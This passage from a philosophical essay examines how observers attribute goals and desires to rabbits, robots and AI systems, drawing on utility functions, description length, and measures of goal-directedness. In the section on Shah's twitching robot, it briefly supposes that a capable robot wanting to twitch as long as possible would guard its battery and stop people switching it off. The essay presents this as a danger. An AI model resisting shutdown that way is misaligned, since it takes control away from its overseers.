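where P(system | u) is how likely a roughly rational agent would be to choose that system in order to maximise u, and P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal to begin with. A function made to measure for the rabbit scores very well on fit. Oesterheld relies on P(u) to bring it down again, and he mentions utility functions "specifically suited to be fulfilled by the structure in question" as the kind it should catch.

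Suppose an observer watches a rabbit in ten situations, with four possible acts in each, and it takes the safest act every time. The rabbit could have behaved in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and each has its own deflationary reading. The matching reading gives the observed behavior a probability of 1. If a rabbit that wants safety picks the safest act nine times in ten, the ordinary reading gives the same behavior a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

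Now suppose the observer began with a strong bias towards deflation, giving all the deflationary readings together a probability of 0.99, spread evenly among them, and the desire for safety only 0.01. The deflationary reading that perfectly fits what the rabbit did started with less than one chance in a million, so after watching the rabbit she should think the desire for safety about 3,700 times more probable than that reading.

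The answer depends on spreading the 0.99 evenly across the deflationary readings. If she had put all of it on the one reading in which the rabbit happens to do the safest thing every time, no behaviour would have changed her mind. But she could hardly have picked that reading from a million others without thinking about safety. This leaves open how much less plausible a function should be when it is made to fit the behaviour, which could be measured, for example, by counting the bits needed to write the function down.

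### Maurice stays at home

The same problem arises in decision theory, where it threatens the idea that choices can be inconsistent at all. John Broome discussed it in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and used it against a popular view of rationality in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He imagines a man called Maurice who is choosing holidays. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains.

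These preferences go round in a circle, and no utility function fits them. But Maurice can reply that staying at home instead of seeing Rome is one outcome, and staying at home out of cowardice is another. Then the following numbers fit all three choices:

- home instead of Rome: 3
- Rome: 2
- mountaineering: 1
- home instead of mountaineering: 0.

Maurice's reply is quite sensible, but anyone can make a reply like it. We can describe every option by the occasion on which it was offered, so that "stamp A at noon" and "stamp A at one o'clock" count as different outcomes. We then give 1 to each option the subject took and 0 to each she turned down. No outcome appears in two choices, so her preferences can't form a circle. This works for the stamp collector who paid 30 cents to end up where she began, the shopper who reversed herself overnight, and the slime mould. It is the deflationary reading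 again, because whatever the subject chose gets a 1.

To be consistent, Maurice still has to prefer staying at home instead of seeing Rome to staying at home instead of mountaineering. But nobody could ever offer him that choice, so nothing he chooses could conflict with that preference.

Broome argues against the view that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but places no limits on what we may prefer. He calls this moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, and argues that it leads to an extreme form on which reason doesn't restrict our choices at all. For consistency to rule anything out, we have to limit which differences between outcomes may count. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice could be such a difference, but not a mere difference of an hour. This limit is a claim about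 what is worth caring about, and the moderate Humean hoped to avoid such claims.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate view. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes a decision problem's description includes everything relevant, which leaves less freedom to redescribe the options than Broome's argument needs. If relevance depends on what the chooser cares about, Maurice may include cowardice in the description when he cares about it, but he may not add it afterwards to escape a contradiction.

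This is a good answer for people, because we can ask Maurice what matters to him before he chooses. We can't ask a rabbit, so for animals we must rely more on something like Broome's limit. The policy version especially needs such a limit, because it implies that the rabbit cares about swerving left when the fox is on the right, and stops caring about it for no reason when the fox is on the left. On the ordinary reading, the rabbit cares about the same thing throughout, and the fox's position affects only how to get it.

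### A robot that always twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a very simple machine to make a related point. Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Some people concluded from these arguments that a sufficiently advanced AI would have to pursue goals.

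Shah's counterexample is a robot that just twitches. According to a reply to him, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, the robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitches bring about and 0 to anything else. No strategy could score higher, so the robot is coherent. More generally, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

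This robot is different from one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. A capable robot with that aim would have reason to guard its battery and stop people from switching it off, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous. The robot that just twitches would go on twitching while someone reached for the switch. We could watch both for an hour in an empty room without seeing a difference.

The reply accepts Shah's point about the mathematics, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. That seems right. Nobody would find it useful to model the twitching robot this way, for example, because we would have to know all its twitches before we could write down its utility function.

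Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she thinks coherence arguments still give us reason to expect advanced AI to tend that way. But a pressure on agents to become goal-directed as they develop would not show that this robot wants anything now. Shah's example still shows that a system does not have a goal just because its behaviour maximises some utility function.

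### Dancing for its own sake

Some wants really are for an activity and nothing beyond it. People often dance only because they want to dance, not for exercise or admiration. Young rabbits leap and twist in the air when no fox is in sight, and they may want only to leap about.

These wants resemble the ones the deflationary reading attributes, but they don't share their faults. A dancer's want can go unsatisfied, since the band may go home early. It also extends to other circumstances, because she may look for another hall if this one is shut, and it explains why she bought a ticket and took lessons. Most importantly, what she wanted can differ from what she did. If she treads on her partner's foot, that is part of what she did that evening but not part of what she wanted. On either deflationary version, she wanted to tread on the foot as much as she wanted to waltz.

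So we can't reject a reading just because the desire it attributes is for the activity itself. It would be unusual for a rabbit to want to run for the sake of running, but we could look for evidence of it. We would expect such a rabbit to run when nothing was chasing it, and not to be eager to stop when it reached its burrow.

### The robot that fires at blue

In other cases a thinner description is right because the system doesn't want anything. The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at any part of the image where the blue value exceeds a threshold. Someone watching it destroy one blue object after another would conclude that it aims to rid the world of blue.

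Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. To reduce the amount of blue, the robot would have to destroy the projector. It ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and does the same every time it enters the room. Next he fits a lens that inverts the colours. The robot doesn't resist, and then fires at yellow things. Even if it had a separate module with human intelligence that understood holograms, its program would still make it fire as before.

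We could save the claim about the robot's aim by adding exceptions, and say that it minimises whatever its present camera registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where we bend a line through every data point until it is no use for predicting the next one. He concludes that the robot just does what its program specifies and isn't minimising anything. Any aim of getting rid of blue things belonged to whoever built the robot.

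This supports giving the robot a thin description, but not attributing a deflationary want to it. Alexander describes a mechanism without claiming that the robot wants to fire at blue things and cares about nothing else. The same goes for Tomasik's question of whether a knee "prefers" to jerk when someone taps it with a hammer. A doctor would explain the jerk as a reflex, without adding that the knee or the patient wanted to jerk.

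### Telling the rabbit from the robot

To find out whether an act is like the robot's firing, we can change what the act leads to while keeping its trigger the same. The hologram does this because it looks as blue as any blue object, but shooting it achieves nothing. The rabbit's hole could likewise look the same but no longer be safe, perhaps because the rabbit met a ferret there yesterday. If the rabbit still runs into that hole whenever it sees a fox, however often it meets the ferret, its run begins to look like the robot's firing. If it runs to the hedge instead, safety is a better candidate for what it wants. Psychologists run a controlled version of this test when they make a reward worthless and see whether an animal still works for it.

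In *Making Sense of Animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley describes another sign, which is that an intentional agent can try one means to an end, fail, and then try a different one. The blue robot has only one thing to try. A rabbit that finds one entrance blocked and runs round to another is using a second means, and it makes little sense to describe its first attempt as a complete success.

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a system has no aim. Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, imagines a robot that behaves just like the original but works differently inside. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and picks its actions to reduce the number of blue cells. It too would fire at the hologram for ever, but because of a belief it cannot correct. To tell these robots apart, we would have to look at how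 they work. If an animal can learn, its behaviour gives us more evidence, because we can teach it that the hole is dangerous and see whether it changes course.

None of these tests could refute the policy version, because each result can be added to π. But they show how much it leaves unexplained. The blue robot's whole policy follows from a few lines of program that don't mention any purpose, so we lose nothing by describing it without one. But if a rabbit avoids the hole with the ferret, runs round to the second entrance and heads for the hedge when the burrow floods, a desire for safety explains all three actions, while under the policy version they are separate facts.

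A real rabbit may well act partly by reflex and partly on its preferences. Its first leap when something moves suddenly could be as automatic as a knee jerk, even if its choice of burrow depends on where it expects to be safe. The leap would then be poor evidence of what the rabbit wanted, and the choice of burrow would be much better.

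## Choosing between interpretations by simplicity and prediction

A desire for safety explains many of a rabbit's actions at once, while the policy version of the deflationary reading seems to need a separate entry for each. Some researchers try to quantify this advantage by treating each interpretation as a hypothesis and ranking the hypotheses by how simple they are and how well they predict what the system does.

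### Preferences as hypotheses about an object

Oesterheld produces one such ranking with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It makes P(u | object), the probability of a utility function u given an object, proportional to P(object | u) × P(u). Here P(object | u) is the probability that someone trying to maximise u would choose the object, as a householder might choose a thermostat to keep a room warm. For a given goal, the probabilities of choosing each object that could fill the same space must add up to 1, so if a million objects would serve the goal equally well, each gets at most one in a million. P(object | u) is therefore very low when u is the goal of increasing entropy, because nearly any object does that.

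For P(u), Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. A hypothesis whose shortest description in some programming language takes K bits gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A goal of staying warm takes far fewer bits to state than a goal of having every atom exactly where it is now, so it gets a much higher prior probability.

Oesterheld wanted to define exactly what someone should maximise if all that matters is satisfying preferences. He works in grids of cells like the Game of Life, and counts every finite set of cells at every moment as an object. If h is the whole history of the grid, the total is

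Σ (over moments) Σ (over objects) Σ (over u) P(u | object) × u(h).

We don't have to decide beforehand which objects are agents. Oesterheld expects that, for a meaningless object, only utility functions that give every history the same value will get a high probability, and these don't affect how we compare histories.

But even a grid of ten cells contains 1,023 objects at each moment, most of which overlap, so very small probabilities of silly goals might add up. Oesterheld admits that "some kind of trivial agents with trivial preferences" could dominate the total. Checking whether they do is difficult because no program can always find the shortest description of something.

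Tomasik faces the same difficulty when he asks which computation a physical system carries out. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, he imagines five gas molecules. Someone could declare that when molecule 3 is at one exact position, this "means" that the third square of a computer's tape holds a 0. With enough declarations like this, the gas would count as running a program. Tomasik cites the writer Gary Drescher's discussion of such "joke interpretations".

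He doesn't throw the jokes out. He would count every interpretation i of a physical system p, each with a weight w:

value of p = Σ (over i) V(c(p, i)) × w,

where c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under interpretation i, and V is the moral value of that computation. One option is to make w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the number of bits needed to state the interpretation. The gas then gets almost no weight as a computer, because the interpretation has to list a meaning for every molecule at every moment. Tomasik would also lower the weight if the system would have done something else in slightly different conditions.

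These weights strongly favour very simple computations. One example is a machine that moves from one state to another and stops. Any process runs this machine if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Tomasik considers both saying that such computations have hardly any value and accepting that they matter most. A description of a system's desires likewise needs to be more than short, since "it wants nothing in particular" is very short but useless for predicting where a rabbit will run.

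### Twenty escapes in bits

Suppose an observer watches a rabbit escape from a fox 20 times, and each time the rabbit could have run in any of four directions. Naming one of four directions takes 2 bits. On the single-act version, the rabbit had 20 separate wants, one for each run, so the observer has to list all 20 directions, which takes 40 bits.

Now suppose she can state the goal of reaching safety, together with a rule for pursuing it, in 12 bits. That amounts to treating it as one of 4,096 equally plausible candidates. The rule gives the safest direction a probability of 0.9, and the rabbit takes that direction every time. An event with probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits to record, or about 0.15 bits for each run. The total is

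12 + 20 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 12 + 3 = 15 bits.

This is 25 bits less than the list. The odds in favour of the goal are therefore about 2²⁵, or 33 million to 1.

A few mistakes by the rabbit would not change the result. If it ran in a wrong direction twice, each mistake, with a probability of one in thirty, would take 4.9 bits to encode. The total would rise to about 24.5 bits, which still gives odds of roughly 45,000 to 1.

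The number of escapes matters more. After one escape, the single-act version takes only 2 bits to state and the goal takes over 12, and the goal doesn't become the shorter of the two until the seventh. Almost everyone who watches a rabbit has seen others, and what they know about those rabbits also counts in favour of the goal. But for an observer with no other evidence, a single dash would be poor evidence that the rabbit wanted to be safe.

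The 12-bit figure is only an illustration. A language with a single symbol for safety would need fewer bits, and one with no words for foxes or burrows would need many more. The description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. Since the list grows by 2 bits with each escape and the description using the goal grows by only 0.15, the choice of language stops affecting this comparison after enough escapes. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the fixed amount can be as large as you like, so the number of escapes needed may be very large.

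### Three rivals that survive the count

The policy version need not take more than 40 bits to describe, even though it covers every situation the rabbit could face, because a policy doesn't have to be written out as a list. The shortest description of this one may well be "find the safest direction and usually take it". A deflationist can use that description to generate the policy, and then add that the rabbit wanted only to follow the policy.

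Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that some odd pairs of planner and reward function are within a few bits of the simplest pair that produces an agent's policy. Running the planner on the reward function generates the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The odd pairs consist of the policy plus a very short addition.

| Reading | What the observer writes down | Cost for 20 escapes |
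| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-act version | The 20 directions | 40 bits |
| Ordinary reading | The goal of safety and a rule for pursuing it | About 15 bits |
| No goal | The same recipe, plus "it wants nothing and just does what this recipe produces" | A few bits more than 15 |
| Policy version | The same recipe, plus "it wants to do whatever this recipe produces" | A few bits more than 15 |
| Reversed goal | The same recipe, with one minus sign on the goal and another on the planner | A few bits more than 15 |

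The additions are short in any ordinary programming language. The reward function for a rabbit with no goal returns 0 everywhere. The reward function for following the policy only has to check whether two actions match, and its planner only has to pick the action with the highest reward.

If an addition lengthens a reading's description by 5 bits, the ordinary reading is still favored by 32 to 1, but a different description language could shrink or reverse that advantage. Observing more escapes would not help us choose among the readings in the last four rows, because they make exactly the same predictions.

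Armstrong and Mindermann think the ordinary reading of human behavior is the longer one. People make systematic mistakes, so an account of what they really want has to specify which of their choices were mistaken and by how much. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to include what each person would pay, while an account of what the chocolate was worth to them must also include how far the irrelevant number distorted each price.

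They conjecture this but do not prove it. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that people sometimes change their minds about what was rational when someone argues with them. If such judgements followed simply from behaviour, we would expect more agreement. The argument is fairly convincing when applied to people, but a rabbit that nearly always takes the safest direction has few mistakes to explain, so the ordinary interpretation of its behaviour could easily be among the shortest.

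A different measure of simplicity, such as one that counts running time as well as length, may not help. The policy version looks slow to run, because the planner has to check all four directions and work out the whole policy again for each. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a programmer could add a shortcut: if the planner detects that the reward is for following a policy, it runs the policy once and copies the answer. The reading with no goal does not repeat this work, so it needs no shortcut.

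Others have suggested requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex. This would exclude the policy version and the reading with no goal, but not the reading with the reversed goal, whose goal and planner are as close in complexity as those of the ordinary reading. It would also allow a mixture in which the rabbit has no goal when the fox comes from the left and wants to follow its policy when the fox comes from the right.

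### What could break the tie

The choice between the tied readings matters because a machine built to help the rabbit would give the rabbit to the fox if it accepted the reading in which the rabbit wants to be caught.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what someone wants. These assumptions are close to the rule of charity, which excludes the reversed goal. On the interpretive account, being reasonable is part of what makes an interpretation correct, so there is no further question of why the rabbit's real desire should be the one we find reasonable. Someone who thinks of desires as hidden states may still ask that question.

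A single assumption about a system's goal can rule out many interpretations of its actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents whose goal the observer already knows. If such an agent chooses well under many changes to its surroundings, the observer can work out the causal model of the world that its choices imply. The observer does this by finding the point at which the agent switches from one option to another.

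Suppose a rabbit can choose between two holes. An experimenter varies the chance that the left one contains a ferret and lets the rabbit learn each new chance. If the rabbit wants safety and switches to the right hole once the chance passes 30 per cent, it is treating the right hole as about 30 per cent likely to be unsafe. But an observer who assumed the rabbit wanted to be caught would have to conclude that it thinks ferrets make a hole safer. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the rabbit's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle.

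Another way to break the tie is to ask which part of each interpretation explains the behavior. The explanation objection to the policy version also applies to the reading with no goal, because both start with a recipe that mentions safety, and we can delete what they add to it without losing any predictions.

The same argument is much weaker against the reversed goal. We can delete its two minus signs without changing any prediction, but in a language with a word for danger and none for safety, the ordinary goal needs a minus sign. To reject the reversed goal, we need charity or some knowledge of how the rabbit works.

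Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how such knowledge could help. Alice is playing Bob, and her full house of kings and tens loses only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

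If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called if it was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called if it was below one half. This would settle what she wanted, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stood for that. Brains have no such labels, so in practice we would probably watch Alice on other evenings, for instance when she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would be relying on many normative assumptions in doing so.

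Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals leave a recognisable mark inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so there is no single mark to find. The experiment gives reason to doubt that goals can be read directly from weights. It is weak evidence against studying mechanisms in general, because the classifier was given no information about what any network did with an input. In Alice's case, it helps to know how the program uses the cards.

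### Agents and devices

A different question is whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A "device" follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. They give the two kinds equal odds to begin with, so after watching the system,

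P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over all the descriptions of that kind.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first treats the triangle as a device that reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, and the second treats it as an agent heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 900 to 1. The agent description was still favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36.

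The result depends a good deal on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another. The device description would have won if agents had to stick to one goal, but Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, and the agent description won easily. In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device description won. A desire to avoid walls might also have explained this behaviour, but that was not one of the four goals on the list.

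The short list also kept trivial goals out of the experiment. Orseau and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior over all the goals a computer could represent for the general case. That prior again allows the trivial goal of following a given policy, which takes a few more bits to describe than the matching device. A device can also imitate an agent, since a long enough rule can contain a goal and a planner.

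Penalizing devices for their running time counts heavily against this imitation. But agents then incur no penalty for planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by doubling the number of bits counted for a goal. There seems to be no deep reason to double the number rather than triple it, and they acknowledge that the final probability is subjective.

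The method does give sensible results when one description is much shorter than the other. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that chooses good moves without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a thermostat, "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally short, so Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between a device and an agent.

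### A goal for every machine

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a theorem that complicates any such comparison of interpretations. They interpret a system by imagining an environment it might believe it is in, with a signal for success. The interpretation is permissible if the system acts in a way that makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment. They prove that for every deterministic system (one that never acts at random), some imagined environment makes its behaviour the only best one.

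The environment is easy to construct. In it, any departure from what the system would do anyway makes success permanently impossible. This repeats the policy version, but adds a strange belief to the strange goal. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that agents have no special pattern of behaviour by which an observer could recognise them. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question on these grounds whether the approach in *Agents and Devices* can separate agents from everything else.

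The result is different for systems that act at random. If a random mixture of actions is best, each action in the mixture is just as good alone, so acting at random is never the only best behaviour. If a rabbit really did pick its direction at random one time in ten, no goal would make exactly that behaviour the only best one. There are exceptions when a system has limited abilities. For example, a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed one of two identical junctions may do best by deciding at random whether to turn.

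McGregor and colleagues do not try to exclude trivial goals. They admit that their framework shows only which attributions are consistent, not which are better, and they suspect that the better ones can be identified by considering the limits on what real systems can compute. Such limits would be evidence against any interpretation on which a rabbit stores a vast table of situations, but weaker evidence against a policy version that uses the short recipe.

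An observer who can see inside the system can apply a stricter test. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign a set of beliefs to each of a machine's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) The beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires given new information, and the machine must do what is best for its supposed goal, given those beliefs.

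Suppose one state of a rabbit's brain represents an even chance that the fox is on the left. The rabbit then hears a rustle that is four times as likely if the fox is there. Its brain must move to a state that represents an 80 per cent chance, and if the rabbit wants to get away, it must run accordingly. The test is only whether the beliefs are consistent with each other and with what the rabbit does, so they need not be true.

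This test uses the mechanism directly and does not compare predictions. It is also very demanding, because the updating has to be exact, and Biehl and Virgo do not suggest that real animals update this way. Yet the test does not by itself exclude trivial goals. If we interpret a machine as believing that the world has only one possible state, and as getting the same reward whatever it does, then its beliefs never need to change and every action is best, so any machine would seem to pass.

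### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They assume that the chance of an action is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the utility we should expect from the action and β measures competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it nearly always does what is best. For a single decision, the score is

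the highest value, over all β, of the average of log P(action) − log(1/number of actions).

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. With the best value of β, the predicted chance is also 80 per cent. The average of log P(action) is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. For the rabbit's 20 runs in four directions, the highest possible score would be 40 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to list the runs. But the measure doesn't include the length of the goal's description, so a long and contrived goal scores as high as a short one if it predicts the actions equally well.

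MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial goals differently. They let the observer choose which variables a goal may be about, and advise against choosing the system's own actions. They accept that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model for producing the text it produces would tell us little. For the rabbit, we might allow goals about whether the fox catches it but not goals about swerving left.

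This excludes the policy version only because the observer has ruled it out in advance. The same restriction would rule out a dancer's desire to dance. It doesn't rule out the reversed goal, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same score for wanting cheese as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This assumes that systems don't systematically defeat their own aims, which is a modest form of charity.

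The measure does treat an outcome as weak evidence of a goal if the outcome was easy to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible policies for reaching a target on a grid, then repeated this with larger and larger targets. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse searching for cheese in a maze that has none scores zero for wanting cheese, and the cat at the empty mousehole would also score zero for wanting a mouse. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score shows a lack of evidence, not a lack of goals, which is correct in the cat's case.

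Rajcic and Søgaard object that we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or be happy to wait until tomorrow. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a chosen model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise argues that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, but suggests that we might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain.

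The choice of variables does matter, but the objection's conclusion seems too strong. Once we have chosen the variables, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and we can often test one choice against another. For example, if the mouse walks past the cheese after a large meal of grain, we would have predicted this from the goal of not being hungry but not from the goal of getting cheese.

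## Whether a tendency to act is enough for desire

A mouse that scores highly for seeking cheese reliably acts in ways that get it cheese. On the most widely held theory of desire, wanting cheese is nothing more than having roughly that kind of tendency. Some critics describe people who have such a tendency without the desire, and others describe creatures that want something but have no tendency to act in ways that would get it.

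### Acting on beliefs about how to get something

The simplest form of the theory, on which any disposition to bring something about is a desire for it, is too broad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that produces a stutter, but she doesn't want to stutter.

Equating desire with a tendency to act also ignores what people believe. Sam was disposed to eat the wasabi in front of him, but only because he mistook it for avocado.

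Robert Stalnaker's version of the theory (1984) deals with both problems. On his definition, a person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. Nora goes to the kitchen because she believes the tea is there, and she would go to the car if she believed it was there instead. The woman who stutters has no such flexible tendency. For example, she doesn't look for words she expects to stumble over.

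Michael Smith bases a similar theory on "direction of fit", which Anscombe illustrated with a shopping list. If a man has butter on his list but buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought. If a detective following him writes down "butter" when he buys margarine, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Smith explains the difference by what happens to beliefs and desires when a person finds that the world doesn't match them. Nora's belief that there is tea in the tin tends to disappear when she finds the tin empty, but her desire for tea tends to survive and disposes her to buy some.

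On this theory, a rabbit that wanted to swerve left at the bramble for its own sake would be disposed to go back there when no fox was around. As far as anyone can tell, rabbits don't do this.

Dennis Stampe objected that beliefs can also dispose people to do things they don't want to do. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and serve that way because the thought has unsettled him. But he isn't disposed to do *whatever* he believes would lose him the point, such as stepping over the baseline. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, avoid the objection by defining desires as states whose biological function is to produce action, since it isn't the function of the player's worry to make him serve badly.

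### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined himself disposed to turn on every radio he saw was off. He would not do this to hear music, news or anything else, or for any other purpose. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that a man like this isn't acting by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes the radio is wired with explosives. They also suppose that he never feels attracted to turning radios on.

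They use the case to argue that a disposition to act is not sufficient for desire:

1. If wanting something is only being disposed to bring it about, the man wants to turn on radios.
2. Anyone who wants something for its own sake has at least some reason to pursue it.
3. The man has no reason at all to turn on radios.
4. So he doesn't want to turn them on, and wanting is more than a disposition to act.

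Quinn was confident that the man has no reason to turn on radios, but "not at all sure" whether he wants to. Smithies and Weiss argue for the claim about reasons on the grounds that someone has a reason to act only if it would be reasonable for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. If the man reflects, he will notice that he doesn't feel like listening to the radio and that nobody benefits from what he is doing. He will know about his tendency only from observing himself, and the mere fact that he keeps turning on radios is no reason to turn on another.

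A defender of the dispositional theory can accept all this and say that the man does want to turn on radios, but that wanting something doesn't always give a reason to do it. Donald Davidson mentioned a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and it is natural to say that he has no reason to drink it. Smithies and Weiss reply that he does have a reason, but a far stronger one not to make himself ill. They think our ordinary concept of desire includes the idea that desires provide reasons as well as cause actions.

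But we often attribute desires to explain what people do, without trying to justify it. In Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker distinguish showing that someone had good reason to act from making sense of her behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. If we learn that the man is after radios, we can understand why he went upstairs, even if we think he had no good reason to go.

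Another reply is that the radio man's disposition is too narrow to be a desire even on the dispositional theory. In Quinn's description, the sight of a silent radio prompts the man to turn it on. It doesn't follow that he would repair a broken radio, pay his neighbours to leave theirs on, or act if someone switched one off in the next room. If he would do none of these things, he isn't disposed to do whatever he believes would get radios turned on, and he is more like the robot that fires at blue. If he would do all of them, the case is a much less convincing counterexample, because a man who spends his savings on keeping radios playing does seem to want them on, however strange we find it.

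The man would still get nothing out of it. Michael Smith wrote in 2011 that the man's disposition falls short of desire because he would not like the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss think that liking is the wrong feeling to look for, because people can want things they turn out not to enjoy. Someone may look forward to retirement for years and then find it boring. She wanted it because she felt attracted to the prospect. On their theory, a desire for something for its own sake is a feeling of attraction to it, or a disposition to have that feeling.

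Quinn's requirement that the man believe there is something good about turning on radios seems too demanding. As Smithies and Weiss point out, a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of value. People can also want things they see nothing good in. Döring and Eker give the example of someone at a business meeting who feels like telling a joke that she knows is offensive and not even slightly funny.

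If Smithies and Weiss are right, a fleeing rabbit wants to escape only if it is disposed to feel averse to being caught or attracted to getting away, and its running is at best indirect evidence of that. But they accept that a broader class of states combines with representations to produce behaviour, and that unconscious creatures can have such states. Someone who calls these states desires may disagree with Smithies and Weiss mainly about terminology, although the difference could matter a great deal when we ask which desires affect how well a life goes.

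### Creatures that watch the weather

Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that a disposition to act isn't necessary for desire either. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts and emotions, but by nature they can't do anything, not even set out to imagine something. A Weather Watcher might still long for the sun all morning and be miserable when it rains, so Strawson concluded that these creatures have desires without any disposition to act.

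Döring and Eker reply that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, but that nothing could ever trigger them. One of them, Wendy, longs for snow and dislikes rain. If she could imagine things at will, and thought that imagining a kind of weather would help to bring it about, she would imagine a snow shower and not a rain shower. She can never imagine things at will, but Döring and Eker think there is still a fact about which she would imagine, and that it depends on how her mind is now.

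Strawson would not count this as a disposition, because he holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends this limit with an example. Suppose he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into a copy of him, but that does not show that the pile is disposed to applaud.

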